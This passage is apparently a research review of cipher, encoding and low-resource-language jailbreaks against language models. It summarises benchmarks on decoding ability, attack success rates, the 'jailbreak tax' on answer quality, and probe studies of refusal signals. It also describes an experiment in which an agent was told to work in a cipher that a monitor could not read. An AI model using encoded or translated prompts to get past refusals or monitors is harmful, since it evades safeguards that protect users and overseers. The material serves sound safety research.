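These tests can be much stricter. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on texts that averaged 134 characters and often contained names, dates and long numbers. Each prompt included three examples from which the model had to infer the cipher, and an answer counted only if every character was correct. On ROT13, two versions of GPT-4o scored 26% and 38%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 60%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83%. Most of the open models without reasoning scored below 3%. The best average across all nine ciphers was 45%.

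A model can score low on an exact-match decoding test and still understand an encoded request, because one wrong digit in a passport number makes an answer incorrect but leaves the sentence clear. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, GPT-4o mini exactly decoded only 41% of texts encoded with a three-place alphabet shift, but its average similarity to the original text was 0.86, where 1 means identical. Exact-match scores therefore give a lower bound on how often a model decodes a request well enough for a jailbreak.

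Some models can now read Base64 without reasoning step by step or using software. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 harmless texts without either kind of help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, and GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, got 65.8%. Models with about 8 billion parameters could barely do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also perfectly decoded 58% of strings of about 130 random characters, so it must have learned something closer to the actual procedure than a list of common words.

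Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer models could use private codes that had made older models produce gibberish.

Safety systems now make it harder to measure how well some models read encoded text. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off Anthropic's filters too often. Invent with Python (2026) describes a harmless test of the Caesar cipher (an alphabet shift) in which the filters for Claude Opus 4.6 paused the chat. Anthropic's help page advised users to avoid Base64 and other text that looks like a cipher. A low score for such a model could reflect blocking as easily as an inability to read the text.

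### Reading a code and breaking one

By 2026, AI systems could also break codes without knowing the key. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the cryptographic schemes with known practical attacks. In October, Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026).

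These successes required a different skill from reading a simple encoded request. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a message from the German cipher machine. The model guessed that a repeated place name appeared in the text, wrote a simulator and search software, and looked for the key. The same model took six hours to solve the 1809 letter in the Straits Times report. A chat model that receives a request in ROT13 usually has to interpret it within a single reply.

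A model that can write and run a program can decode Base64 or any known cipher exactly, so an AI agent with such tools should decode close to 100% of requests in common encodings and ciphers. The attack success rate would then depend almost entirely on whether the model complies. A model's score without tools could also greatly understate what it can decode in ordinary use.

*Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model could not decipher encoded text. The texts were in several languages with their letters replaced, and the model was told neither the language nor the cipher. It usually guessed English, even when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. This limit offers little protection against jailbreaks, because a user who wants an answer can choose a public code or explain the rule in the prompt.

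## Experiments that vary how hard the code is

Most jailbreak tests use fixed ciphers, which a model can often read either almost perfectly or hardly at all. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* scored how accurately five models decoded harmless text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 on an alphabet shift, a reversed alphabet and Morse code, but no more than 0.12 on four other classical ciphers. GPT-4o mini had a few scores in between. Researchers can't gradually increase the difficulty of a fixed cipher such as Morse code to find the point at which a model's refusals begin to fail.

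Fixed ciphers differ in familiarity as well as difficulty. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by inventing a family of codes, teaching each one in the prompt and changing the difficulty in small steps. For example, a code that replaces one word in ten with another is easier to read than one that replaces half the words, and a model is unlikely to have seen either in training.

### A harmless test of adjustable codes

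*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applied word-swapping codes like this to harmless tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. In one code, "school" might always become "apple". The prompt contained solved examples in the code but no list of the swaps, so the model had to work them out.

A model can often judge a review from the words that aren't encoded, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it decoded anything. Fang and colleagues therefore added a control that can't be decoded, because a swapped word gets a new random replacement each time it appears. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much the model gained from learning the code.

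Accuracy fell smoothly as the codes swapped more words, but the gain from decoding was small. With 20 solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of coded Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 64.7% in the control. Random guessing would get about half right, so roughly two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing did not depend on decoding.

Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on both the real codes and the control, but the gap between the two scores was no larger, so it was better at the tasks without being clearly better at decoding. Newer models that reason before they answer might gain more. Still, a stronger model's higher score on coded questions is weak evidence that it decodes better unless the test includes a control like this one.

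### Refusals give way to harmful answers, then to nonsense

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested jailbreaks using randomly generated codes at several levels of difficulty. They taught each code to the model in the prompt and wrote harmful requests in it.

They sorted the replies in most detail for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the least expensive models in the study. Both models often refused when the codes were easiest. As the codes got harder, refusals fell towards zero and harmful answers became more common. When the codes were harder still, the models repeated phrases, produced jumbled text or restated the request without helping, and the attack success rate fell to zero.

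Huang and colleagues also gave four models coded questions from MMLU, a harmless multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell steadily as the codes got harder. Over a range of difficulty, the attack success rate therefore rose while the models were already getting worse at ordinary questions.

The researchers compared models within a family by plotting each model's attack success rate against its MMLU accuracy in the same kind of code. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, attacks succeeded most often at an intermediate difficulty. The stronger model in each family had a higher peak success rate and reached it at a higher MMLU accuracy, so its harmful answers may also have been better informed.

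The attack success rate for the Gemini models had no such peak. It kept rising as the codes got easier, so the difficulty of the code did not lead these models to comply. This pattern suggests that the codes mostly made it harder for the models to answer.

The comparison within families used only 35 harmful requests. The researchers also tried each request several times with different codes and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, which raises the success rate. For example, a 10% chance of success on each try becomes 41% over five independent tries.

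In the study's larger test, with 320 requests, the stronger model was not always the more vulnerable one. The attack success rate was 59% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o received slightly more attempts per request. Claude 3 Opus had a rate of 78%, compared with 82% for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 86%. Huang and colleagues had tuned their tests mainly on the cheaper models, so the results may understate how vulnerable the stronger ones were. Even so, the link between capability and vulnerability looks weaker here than in the family comparison.

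No model tested in 2024 could use the hardest codes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues expected future models to learn such codes and to become more vulnerable as a result. In Rivasseau's 2026 tests, newer models could use private codes that older ones could not, which suggests that models are learning harder codes as predicted. But attacks with layered ciphers had low success rates against GPT-5, which is evidence against the prediction that models would become more vulnerable.

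### Does the curve show overload?

Huang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for computational overload rather than mismatched generalization, but the rise and fall in attack success fits both explanations.

In these experiments, the harder codes were also less like English. An easy code leaves much of the request readable, like a text with some misspellings, so a model trained to refuse in English may still recognise it, while a hard code changes almost all of the text. Refusals could therefore fall because decoding overloads the model, or because the text looks less like anything in its safety training. At the hardest levels, refusals would disappear under either explanation, because the model can no longer tell what the request is.

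The higher peak for stronger models doesn't settle the question either. In this invented example, two models comply equally often with requests they understand, but the stronger one can decode harder codes.

| Code | Compliance given decoding, both models | Weaker model: decoding rate / attack success rate | Stronger model: decoding rate / attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 5% | 100% / 5% | 100% / 5% |
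| Easy | 30% | 90% / 27% | 100% / 30% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% / 42% | 90% / 54% |
| Hard | 80% | 20% / 16% | 80% / 64% |
| Very hard | 80% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 16% |

The stronger model's peak is higher and comes at a harder code, even though the models differ only in how well they decode. Compliance could rise down the table for either reason.

A better test would compare a weaker and a stronger model on a code that both read almost perfectly, because only the overload explanation predicts that the stronger model would refuse more often just from having spare capacity. Huang and colleagues did not report how many of the harmful requests each model decoded, so their results can't be used for this comparison.

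The fall in MMLU accuracy better supports the overload explanation, which requires that the codes take up capacity the model needs for other work. But accuracy could also fall because the model misreads some questions. To show that decoding uses up capacity, researchers would have to count only the questions the model decoded correctly and find that it still answered them less accurately than the same questions in plain English.

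Another approach is to give the model more work without disguising the request. *LongSafety* (2025) paired plain-language requests with background text of different lengths. The Llama 3.1 models gave fewer safe answers as the text grew longer, as expected if overload makes models less safe. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply with the first 500 words, then hardly changed as the text grew much longer. If the amount of reading were the cause, the rate should have kept falling. The background text was related to the request's sensitive topic, so its content may have caused the early drop.

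*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents with very long prompts. Their task performance had fallen sharply by the time prompts reached about 100,000 tokens, but their refusal rates changed unpredictably, and some models refused significantly more. Overloading a model can evidently make it worse at its task without making it more compliant. Teaching a code also takes a long prompt, so in Huang and colleagues' experiments the length alone could have changed how often the models refused.

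In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) measured an internal signal that normally distinguishes sensitive requests from harmless ones in three small open models. When the requests were written in a letter-substitution cipher taught in the prompt, the signal was 66% to 88% weaker than in plain English. In one model, Phi-4-mini, it grew stronger again in later layers, after the point where the model normally begins to form a refusal. The model may have worked out the meaning too late to trigger a refusal, but Frank cautions that the later signal could come from processing the cipher and does not prove that the model understood the request.

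Frank then copied the activity of one component of Phi-4-mini from the plain-English version of each request into the coded version. An automated check counted no refusals in the cipher before this change and 58 out of 120 after it. This is evidence against the strongest form of overload, because the model could still produce a refusal while handling the cipher but had lacked the signal to start one. A similar test on Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, but this is weak evidence because the same check found only nine refusals from that model even in plain English.

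Huang and colleagues also found that a separate guard model as capable as the main one blocked only a small share of the attacks, even though it didn't have to write an answer. Overall, the evidence shows that difficult codes make models less capable, but not that this loss of capability stops them from refusing. Mismatched generalization remains at least as good an explanation.

### What a jailbreak does to the quality of an answer

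The fall in MMLU accuracy also means that a model that stops refusing may still give a poor answer. In Huang and colleagues' larger test, people reviewed the answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and rejected those that were wrong, vague or of no practical use. This lowered the attack success rates by 3 to 18 percentage points.

This loss of quality is hard to measure with harmful requests, because a vague answer may mean either that the jailbreak confused the model or that the model was partly refusing. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) separated these two causes in two experiments with 37 jailbreaks. In one, the researchers used Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training, so a poor answer could not be a partial refusal. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.

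In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers. Unusual encodings seemed especially likely to make models less capable. Earlier studies often gave a high score to any answer that was not a refusal, so they probably overstated how much useful help an attacker could get.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy during a jailbreak. The researchers made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, either through an instruction in the prompt or through training, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote arithmetic problems to be about sinister subjects, which triggered the model's own safety training. They kept only problems that the model could solve when rewritten about odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns, so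 that the strange wording would not explain a wrong answer.

They define the jailbreak tax as a relative loss:

jailbreak tax = (plain accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) / plain accuracy

The accuracy through the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count toward the tax. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 sums right. Through a jailbreak, it refuses 50 and gets 30 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy on the sums it answered is 60%, so the absolute loss is 20 percentage points and the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

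The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from a method in which another model rewrites the prompt. Methods with similar success rates could have very different taxes. When the researchers reversed the instruction or training that had made a model refuse, its accuracy returned to normal, so the loss came from the jailbreaks rather than from the safety measures.

None of the eight jailbreaks in the study used a cipher, so the 92% figure does not measure how much a code reduces a model's ability. One jailbreak translated the questions into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which lowered a Llama model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40% of its original value.

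### Newer and stronger models lose less

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks and tested five Claude models, including Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would do the same.

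The accuracies and losses in this table are averages across the five benchmarks, calculated from the scores that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Accuracy through jailbreaks | Absolute loss (percentage points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
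| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Both measures of loss fall as the models get stronger. Haiku 4.5 loses about a third of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking loses less than a twelfth. Opus at that setting is more accurate on average when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 is on plain questions.

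Absolute and relative losses can also move in opposite directions. On CloningScenarios, a benchmark of long laboratory problems, Haiku's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 39.7%, a loss of 17.9 points, or 31%. Accuracy for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its absolute loss was larger, at 23.8 points, but its relative loss was smaller, at 25%, because it started from a higher accuracy.

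CloningScenarios accounts for two-thirds of Opus 4.6's total remaining loss at maximum thinking. The loss on the other four benchmarks averaged only 2.9 points. The CloningScenarios scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions, each worth three points, so the exact size of the loss on it is uncertain.

Correct guesses make the loss in weaker models look somewhat smaller than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%. A model that understood nothing would still get about 25%, so Haiku lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. In many of the tests, the model also saw the answer choices in plain text after working on the coded question, so it could sometimes have picked the right one without decoding the question.

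### How much of the loss comes from decoding

Better decoding seems to explain much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy in the GPQA transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so decoding success statistically accounts for about 63% of the variation in accuracy. Opus also decoded several ciphers that Haiku could not. But the correlation comes from one benchmark and three models, and stronger models are better at both decoding and science, which would produce some correlation even if decoding did not affect accuracy.

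Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to produce a greater relative loss, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also measured how unusual each prompt was by how poorly Sonnet 4.5 could predict its text, and found no significant relationship with the loss. For answering questions, the amount of text to decode seems to matter more than how unusual it is.

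A similar analysis of refusals could help separate overload from mismatched generalization. Overload would be the more likely explanation if refusals also failed more often as prompts got longer, regardless of how unusual the prompts were, and mismatched generalization would be more likely if refusals failed mainly on unusual prompts, although text that is hard to predict can still appear in safety training.

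Scores also fell more on questions that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks.

### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most jailbreaks, the jailbreak tax was about as high on the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that it fell steadily as Claude models became more capable.

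The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. A cipher preserves the question, so a model that decodes better can recover all of it. When another model rewrites a prompt, it may change or obscure information the answer depends on, and even a stronger model cannot recover lost information. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question's content, but it may not always have complied. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that inserted or encoded the original question by a fixed procedure.

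The models differed too. Llama 3.1, from 2024, lacked the extended reasoning that helped Opus 4.6. Zhu and colleagues also kept the best of ten ways of prompting, which would favour models that can use more elaborate instructions. They tested only Claude models, so the steady fall may not hold to the same degree in other families.

### Retained ability and refusal

A smaller jailbreak tax does not mean that a model is easier to jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues measured how many harmless questions the models got right, which they had little reason to refuse, but not how often the same models would have refused harmful requests in the same ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks in their study could not get past Anthropic's current safeguards.

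Suppose a weak model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests through a cipher and gets 40% of those answers right, while a stronger model answers only two and gets both right. The weak model gives 16 correct answers and the stronger one gives two, even though the stronger model loses no accuracy. The jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) matters once a jailbreak has worked, because it then determines how useful the answer is.

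Zhu and colleagues advise that safety assessments should not rely on codes to spoil the answers of a model that fails to refuse, as developers might once have done. For the strongest model they tested, codes reduced performance on most benchmarks too little to offer much protection, so refusals and other safeguards have to provide nearly all of it.

The loss may be larger in longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave biology research tasks to an AI agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing. When the instructions arrived in a cipher, the agent decoded them once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. The researchers then adapted nine jailbreaks and, for the five that used ciphers, told the agent to keep working in the cipher. The agent's score fell by an average of 40% across the jailbreaks, compared with about 11% for the ordinary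 version of the model on single questions. The agent also kept switching back to plain text, so the test doesn't show how well an agent could work entirely in a cipher.

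## Benchmarks across high-resource and low-resource languages

Safety training may include few or no refusals in a language such as Zulu, so prompts in that language can test mismatched generalization without requiring the model to work out a code. In October 2023, two groups of researchers reported that OpenAI's models refused harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training data.

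### The early results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. The attack success rate was about 1% in English and 79% for four low-resource languages combined.

The 79% figure counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four languages. Rates for single languages ranged from 16% to 53% and averaged 35%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, compares the 79% with rates below 15% for high-resource languages, but those are rates for single languages. The matching combined rates are 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four mid-resource languages,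 still far below 79%.

The hand-sorted replies also show roughly whether GPT-4 understood a request, separately from whether it complied. In this table, any clear reply counts as a sign of understanding.

| Language | Decoding rate | Attack success rate | Compliance given decoding (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Hindi | 98% | 7% | 7% |
| Bengali | 94% | 13% | 14% |
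| Scottish Gaelic | 88% | 43% | 49% |
| Zulu | 70% | 53% | 76% |
| Guaraní | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Hmong | 33% | 29% | 86% |

Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded about as often in Guaraní as in Bengali, but GPT-4 understood only a third of the Guaraní requests and complied with those more than three times as often as with the Bengali requests it understood. It probably understood somewhat more requests than this measure shows, because it sometimes replied by translating the request into English, which counted as unclear. Other unclear replies were misreadings, as when it took a computer script for a theatre script.

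The same version of GPT-4 refused 99.6% of the requests in Base64, although earlier that year Wei and colleagues had measured a 34% success rate for Base64 attacks. The studies used different requests, but Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against Base64. If so, OpenAI had protected GPT-4 against a well-known encoding within months while leaving it vulnerable to requests in many languages.

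For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The paper separates accidental exposure, in which people ask in their own language and happen to get an unsafe answer, from deliberate attacks, in which the user adds a jailbreak prompt found online. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

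| Scenario and model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Accidental, GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Deliberate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Deliberate, GPT-4 | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

The amount of training data matters much less in the deliberate attacks, probably because the added prompt causes most of the unsafe responses. That prompt was originally in English. When Deng and colleagues translated it too, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average unsafe rate across the nine languages fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They suggest that the model could not fully understand the translated prompt.

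GPT-4's rate for low-resource languages was 10% in Deng and colleagues' study but averaged 35% in Yong and colleagues', although both groups used the same version of the model. Much of the difference comes from which languages they count as low-resource. Deng and colleagues use the term for languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public web crawl, and they chose Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in their middle group. Both studies found a rate of about 13% for Bengali.

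Deng and colleagues tried multilingual safety training, which should help if mismatched generalization is the cause. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 examples in the ten languages, 30% of them about unsafe requests. Its average unsafe rate in the accidental scenario fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. This supports the explanation, although they tested only languages that the new training covered. Accuracy on two sets of harmless comprehension questions also fell, from 47% to 35%, as the share of safety examples in the training data rose from zero to 100%.

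### Is there a capability threshold?

GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely read Base64, so Base64 jailbreaks rarely worked on it. It could read most of the languages in Deng and colleagues' test, where only 3% of its non-English replies were invalid, meaning irrelevant or incoherent. GPT-4 had little room to improve at understanding these languages, and it was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo in seven of the nine, although it was less safe with Base64.

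Deng and colleagues also tested three weaker open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and their results show what happens when a model understands a language poorly. The next table averages these results for Bengali and Swahili, and counts a prompt as understood unless the reply was invalid.

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Decoding rate, Bengali and Swahili | Attack success rate | Compliance given decoding (own calculation) |
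|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| SeaLLM v2 | 1.3% | 38% | 28% | 74% |
| Vicuna | 57.1% | 36% | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 96% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 97% | 10% | 10% |

SeaLLM, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, is the most informative case. In Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, it understood about 95% of the requests and complied with 5% of the ones it understood. In Bengali and Swahili, it understood far fewer requests but complied with most of those it did understand, as mismatched generalization predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training improved SeaLLM's reading of the three Southeast Asian languages as well as its refusals.

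Vicuna had no safety training of its own, so its results show how poor understanding of a language can reduce unsafe answers. It gave unsafe answers less often in Bengali and Swahili than in English because nearly two-thirds of its replies in those languages were invalid. Llama 2 Chat is an exception, with few unsafe answers in any language. It often replied in English, and Deng and colleagues could not tell how much of its low rate came from real caution.

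A jailbreak works only if the model understands some of the request, but it doesn't need to understand much. In a natural language, a few familiar words and names can reveal the topic, so understanding grows gradually, with no clear threshold, whereas a reader who gets half the letters of a cipher wrong may recover nothing. Models also learn to understand some languages earlier than others. By 2023, better comprehension could add little to attack success in Bengali, but GPT-4 still misunderstood most requests in Hmong. A more capable model could therefore become safer in Bengali while becoming less safe in Hmong.

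### Minionese: 18 languages in four tiers

*Minionese* is a larger test of small models. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure, such as a request for a letter encouraging peace. Each pair appears in 18 languages, with four variants per language: plain translation, mixing the language with English, respelling in another alphabet, and repeated machine translation. The 55,440 prompts went to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

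With plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the highest resource tier, which includes English and Spanish, to more than 70% in the two lowest. In the lowest tier, the averages were roughly 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Swahili was an exception. It is one tier higher, but Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of the Swahili requests.

The change between the second and third tiers was abrupt. These figures give the share of cases in which each model mostly refused.

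| Tier | Examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

The percentages appear to count combinations of language and variant rather than single requests, since the third tier has 16 combinations and 5 out of 16 is 31%. Swahili alone cannot explain Llama's drop. Even if all four Swahili combinations were among the 11 failures, Llama would have mostly refused in only 5 of the other 12, or 42%. *Minionese* also reports few combinations with mixed behaviour and interprets this as a threshold in what triggers a refusal.

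The results did not depend on tier alone. Respelling a request had very different effects depending on the language's usual script, and mixing languages weakened refusals to some extent in every tier. For Aya, the paper reports compliance in 95% of the lowest-tier combinations, which is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate of zero in two of the 20.

### When an irrelevant answer counts as harmful

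*Minionese* counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, except very short replies and replies in the wrong language, which it filters out. A fluent answer to a different question therefore counts as a success. This matters most in the lowest-resource tier, where the models are most likely to misread the request.

Success rates can depend heavily on how unclear replies are scored. Yong and colleagues counted these replies separately. If they had counted every reply except a refusal as a success, the success rate against GPT-4 would have risen from 29% to 95% in Hmong and from 16% to 82% in Guaraní. *SORRY-Bench* instead counts nonsense as refusal. Llama failed to refuse at least 97% of plain translations in three of the lowest-tier languages, but it did not necessarily give harmful help that often.

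*Minionese* uses pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts to study the models' internal activations. It reports attack success only for the harmful prompts, so its results do not give a harm gap. Results for the harmless prompts could have helped to separate misunderstanding from compliance.

### Where refusal fails

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the top three language tiers, it scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' activations therefore contained information about harm even in some languages where the models often complied with harmful prompts. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the score fell close to chance in the later layers.

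*Minionese* explains this with a threshold. A model refuses when its activations point far enough in a particular direction, which the researchers estimated from English requests that the model had refused or answered. In the third tier, the models seem to detect harm, but the signal is too weak in that direction to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier, the harm signal itself seems to break down. The researchers found no case in which the signal was strong enough but something suppressed the refusal.

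They also measured the angle between the activations that carry harm information in English and those that carry it in each of the other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees in the highest tier and 85 to 90 in the lowest. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so at that angle half of a signal's strength lies along the English direction. At 85 degrees, less than a tenth does.

The third-tier result fits mismatched generalization closely, because the model has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it. The lowest-tier result is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot read Yoruba would also show no harm signal. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a poorly trained probe could produce the same angles. *Minionese* did not alter the activations to test the explanation, and it covers only small models. Aziz, Hanif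 and Koto examine internal signals in 23 languages.

### Later tests of commercial models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When they sent single translated requests, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (13% in Swahili and 17% in Zulu).

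Marx and Dunaiski conclude that plain translation has become less effective, and compare their results with an 83% rate for Swahili in Deng and colleagues' study. But that rate is for the deliberate scenario, which adds a jailbreak prompt. The rate for plain Swahili was 8%, so there is no clear decline in that language. Zulu is better evidence of progress, since GPT-4 had answered 53% of Zulu requests in 2023. However, the 2023 requests were different, and Marx and Dunaiski used only 47, so a single reply changes their rates by about two percentage points.

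Longer conversations produced far more harmful answers. The average rate was highest in English, at 73%, followed by 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Zulu and Xhosa also had more irrelevant replies, so their lower rates may again reflect misunderstanding rather than safety.

Marx and Dunaiski blame poor translation. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the rates for Zulu and Xhosa rose by 12 to 13 points. But the English rate rose by 15 points, even though no translation was needed. Much of the increase probably came from the speakers adapting to each reply, which a fixed script cannot do.

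Translation errors in either the prompts or the responses can distort a test's results. Marx and Dunaiski checked their prompts by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals, but this misses any wrong word that translates back into the right one. Deng and colleagues compared machine and human translations of prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unsafe rate hardly changed, at 11.2% with machine translations and 10.2% with human ones, though machine translation may be worse in languages with even less data than those they tested.

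Judging replies in English creates a similar problem. *Minionese* translated replies into English before a classifier scored them, and its researchers warn that this may bias the results for the lowest tier. If the translation garbles a polite refusal, the classifier may count it as compliance. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed closely with human judges, but the humans also read machine translations, so their agreement cannot reveal translation errors.

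Developers' reports could fill some of these gaps for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' definition. The model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of the requests without a system prompt and 99.5% with the one Anthropic uses on its website. These results are for the version before Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

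Those figures are pooled across languages, and the card gives no separate rate for each one. If the seven languages had equal numbers of requests, an overall rate of 94.7% could come from one language at 80% and six at about 97%.

Anthropic tested ability in many more languages than it tested refusal in. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. That average does not show the score in Yoruba, but Anthropic clearly expects the model to handle languages for which the card reports no refusal test. Mismatched generalization could therefore occur in those languages, and the published results cannot rule it out.

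### Who bears the cost

People who speak low-resource languages can encounter weaker safeguards without attempting a jailbreak. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak such languages. Someone in distress may ask a dangerous question in Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, because it is their own language. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 28% of Deng and colleagues' requests in Bengali, compared with less than 1% in English. These requests were chosen to be harmful, so ordinary users would get unsafe answers much less often.

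Translated benchmarks can miss some harms because their requests are usually written in English first. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to Hausa users described toxic local products as safe for people. A user could get such an answer without malicious intent, and a test that counts refusals would not detect it. Lemofouet and colleagues also found far fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions.

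Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing languages in one message is normal in many African communities, while researchers often test it as a way around safeguards. A model that refused all such messages would therefore refuse harmless ones too.

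## What the model's internal activations show

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, we cannot tell from the reply whether it failed to recognise the request as harmful or recognised the harm and answered anyway. Both explanations fit mismatched generalization, but they call for different remedies. A model that missed the harm has to learn what harmful requests look like in Swahili, while one that recognised it only has to learn to act on that recognition. With open models, researchers can look for the difference directly by reading the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt.

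### A score for harm

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These work like coordinates, so prompts the model treats as similar tend to lie close together.

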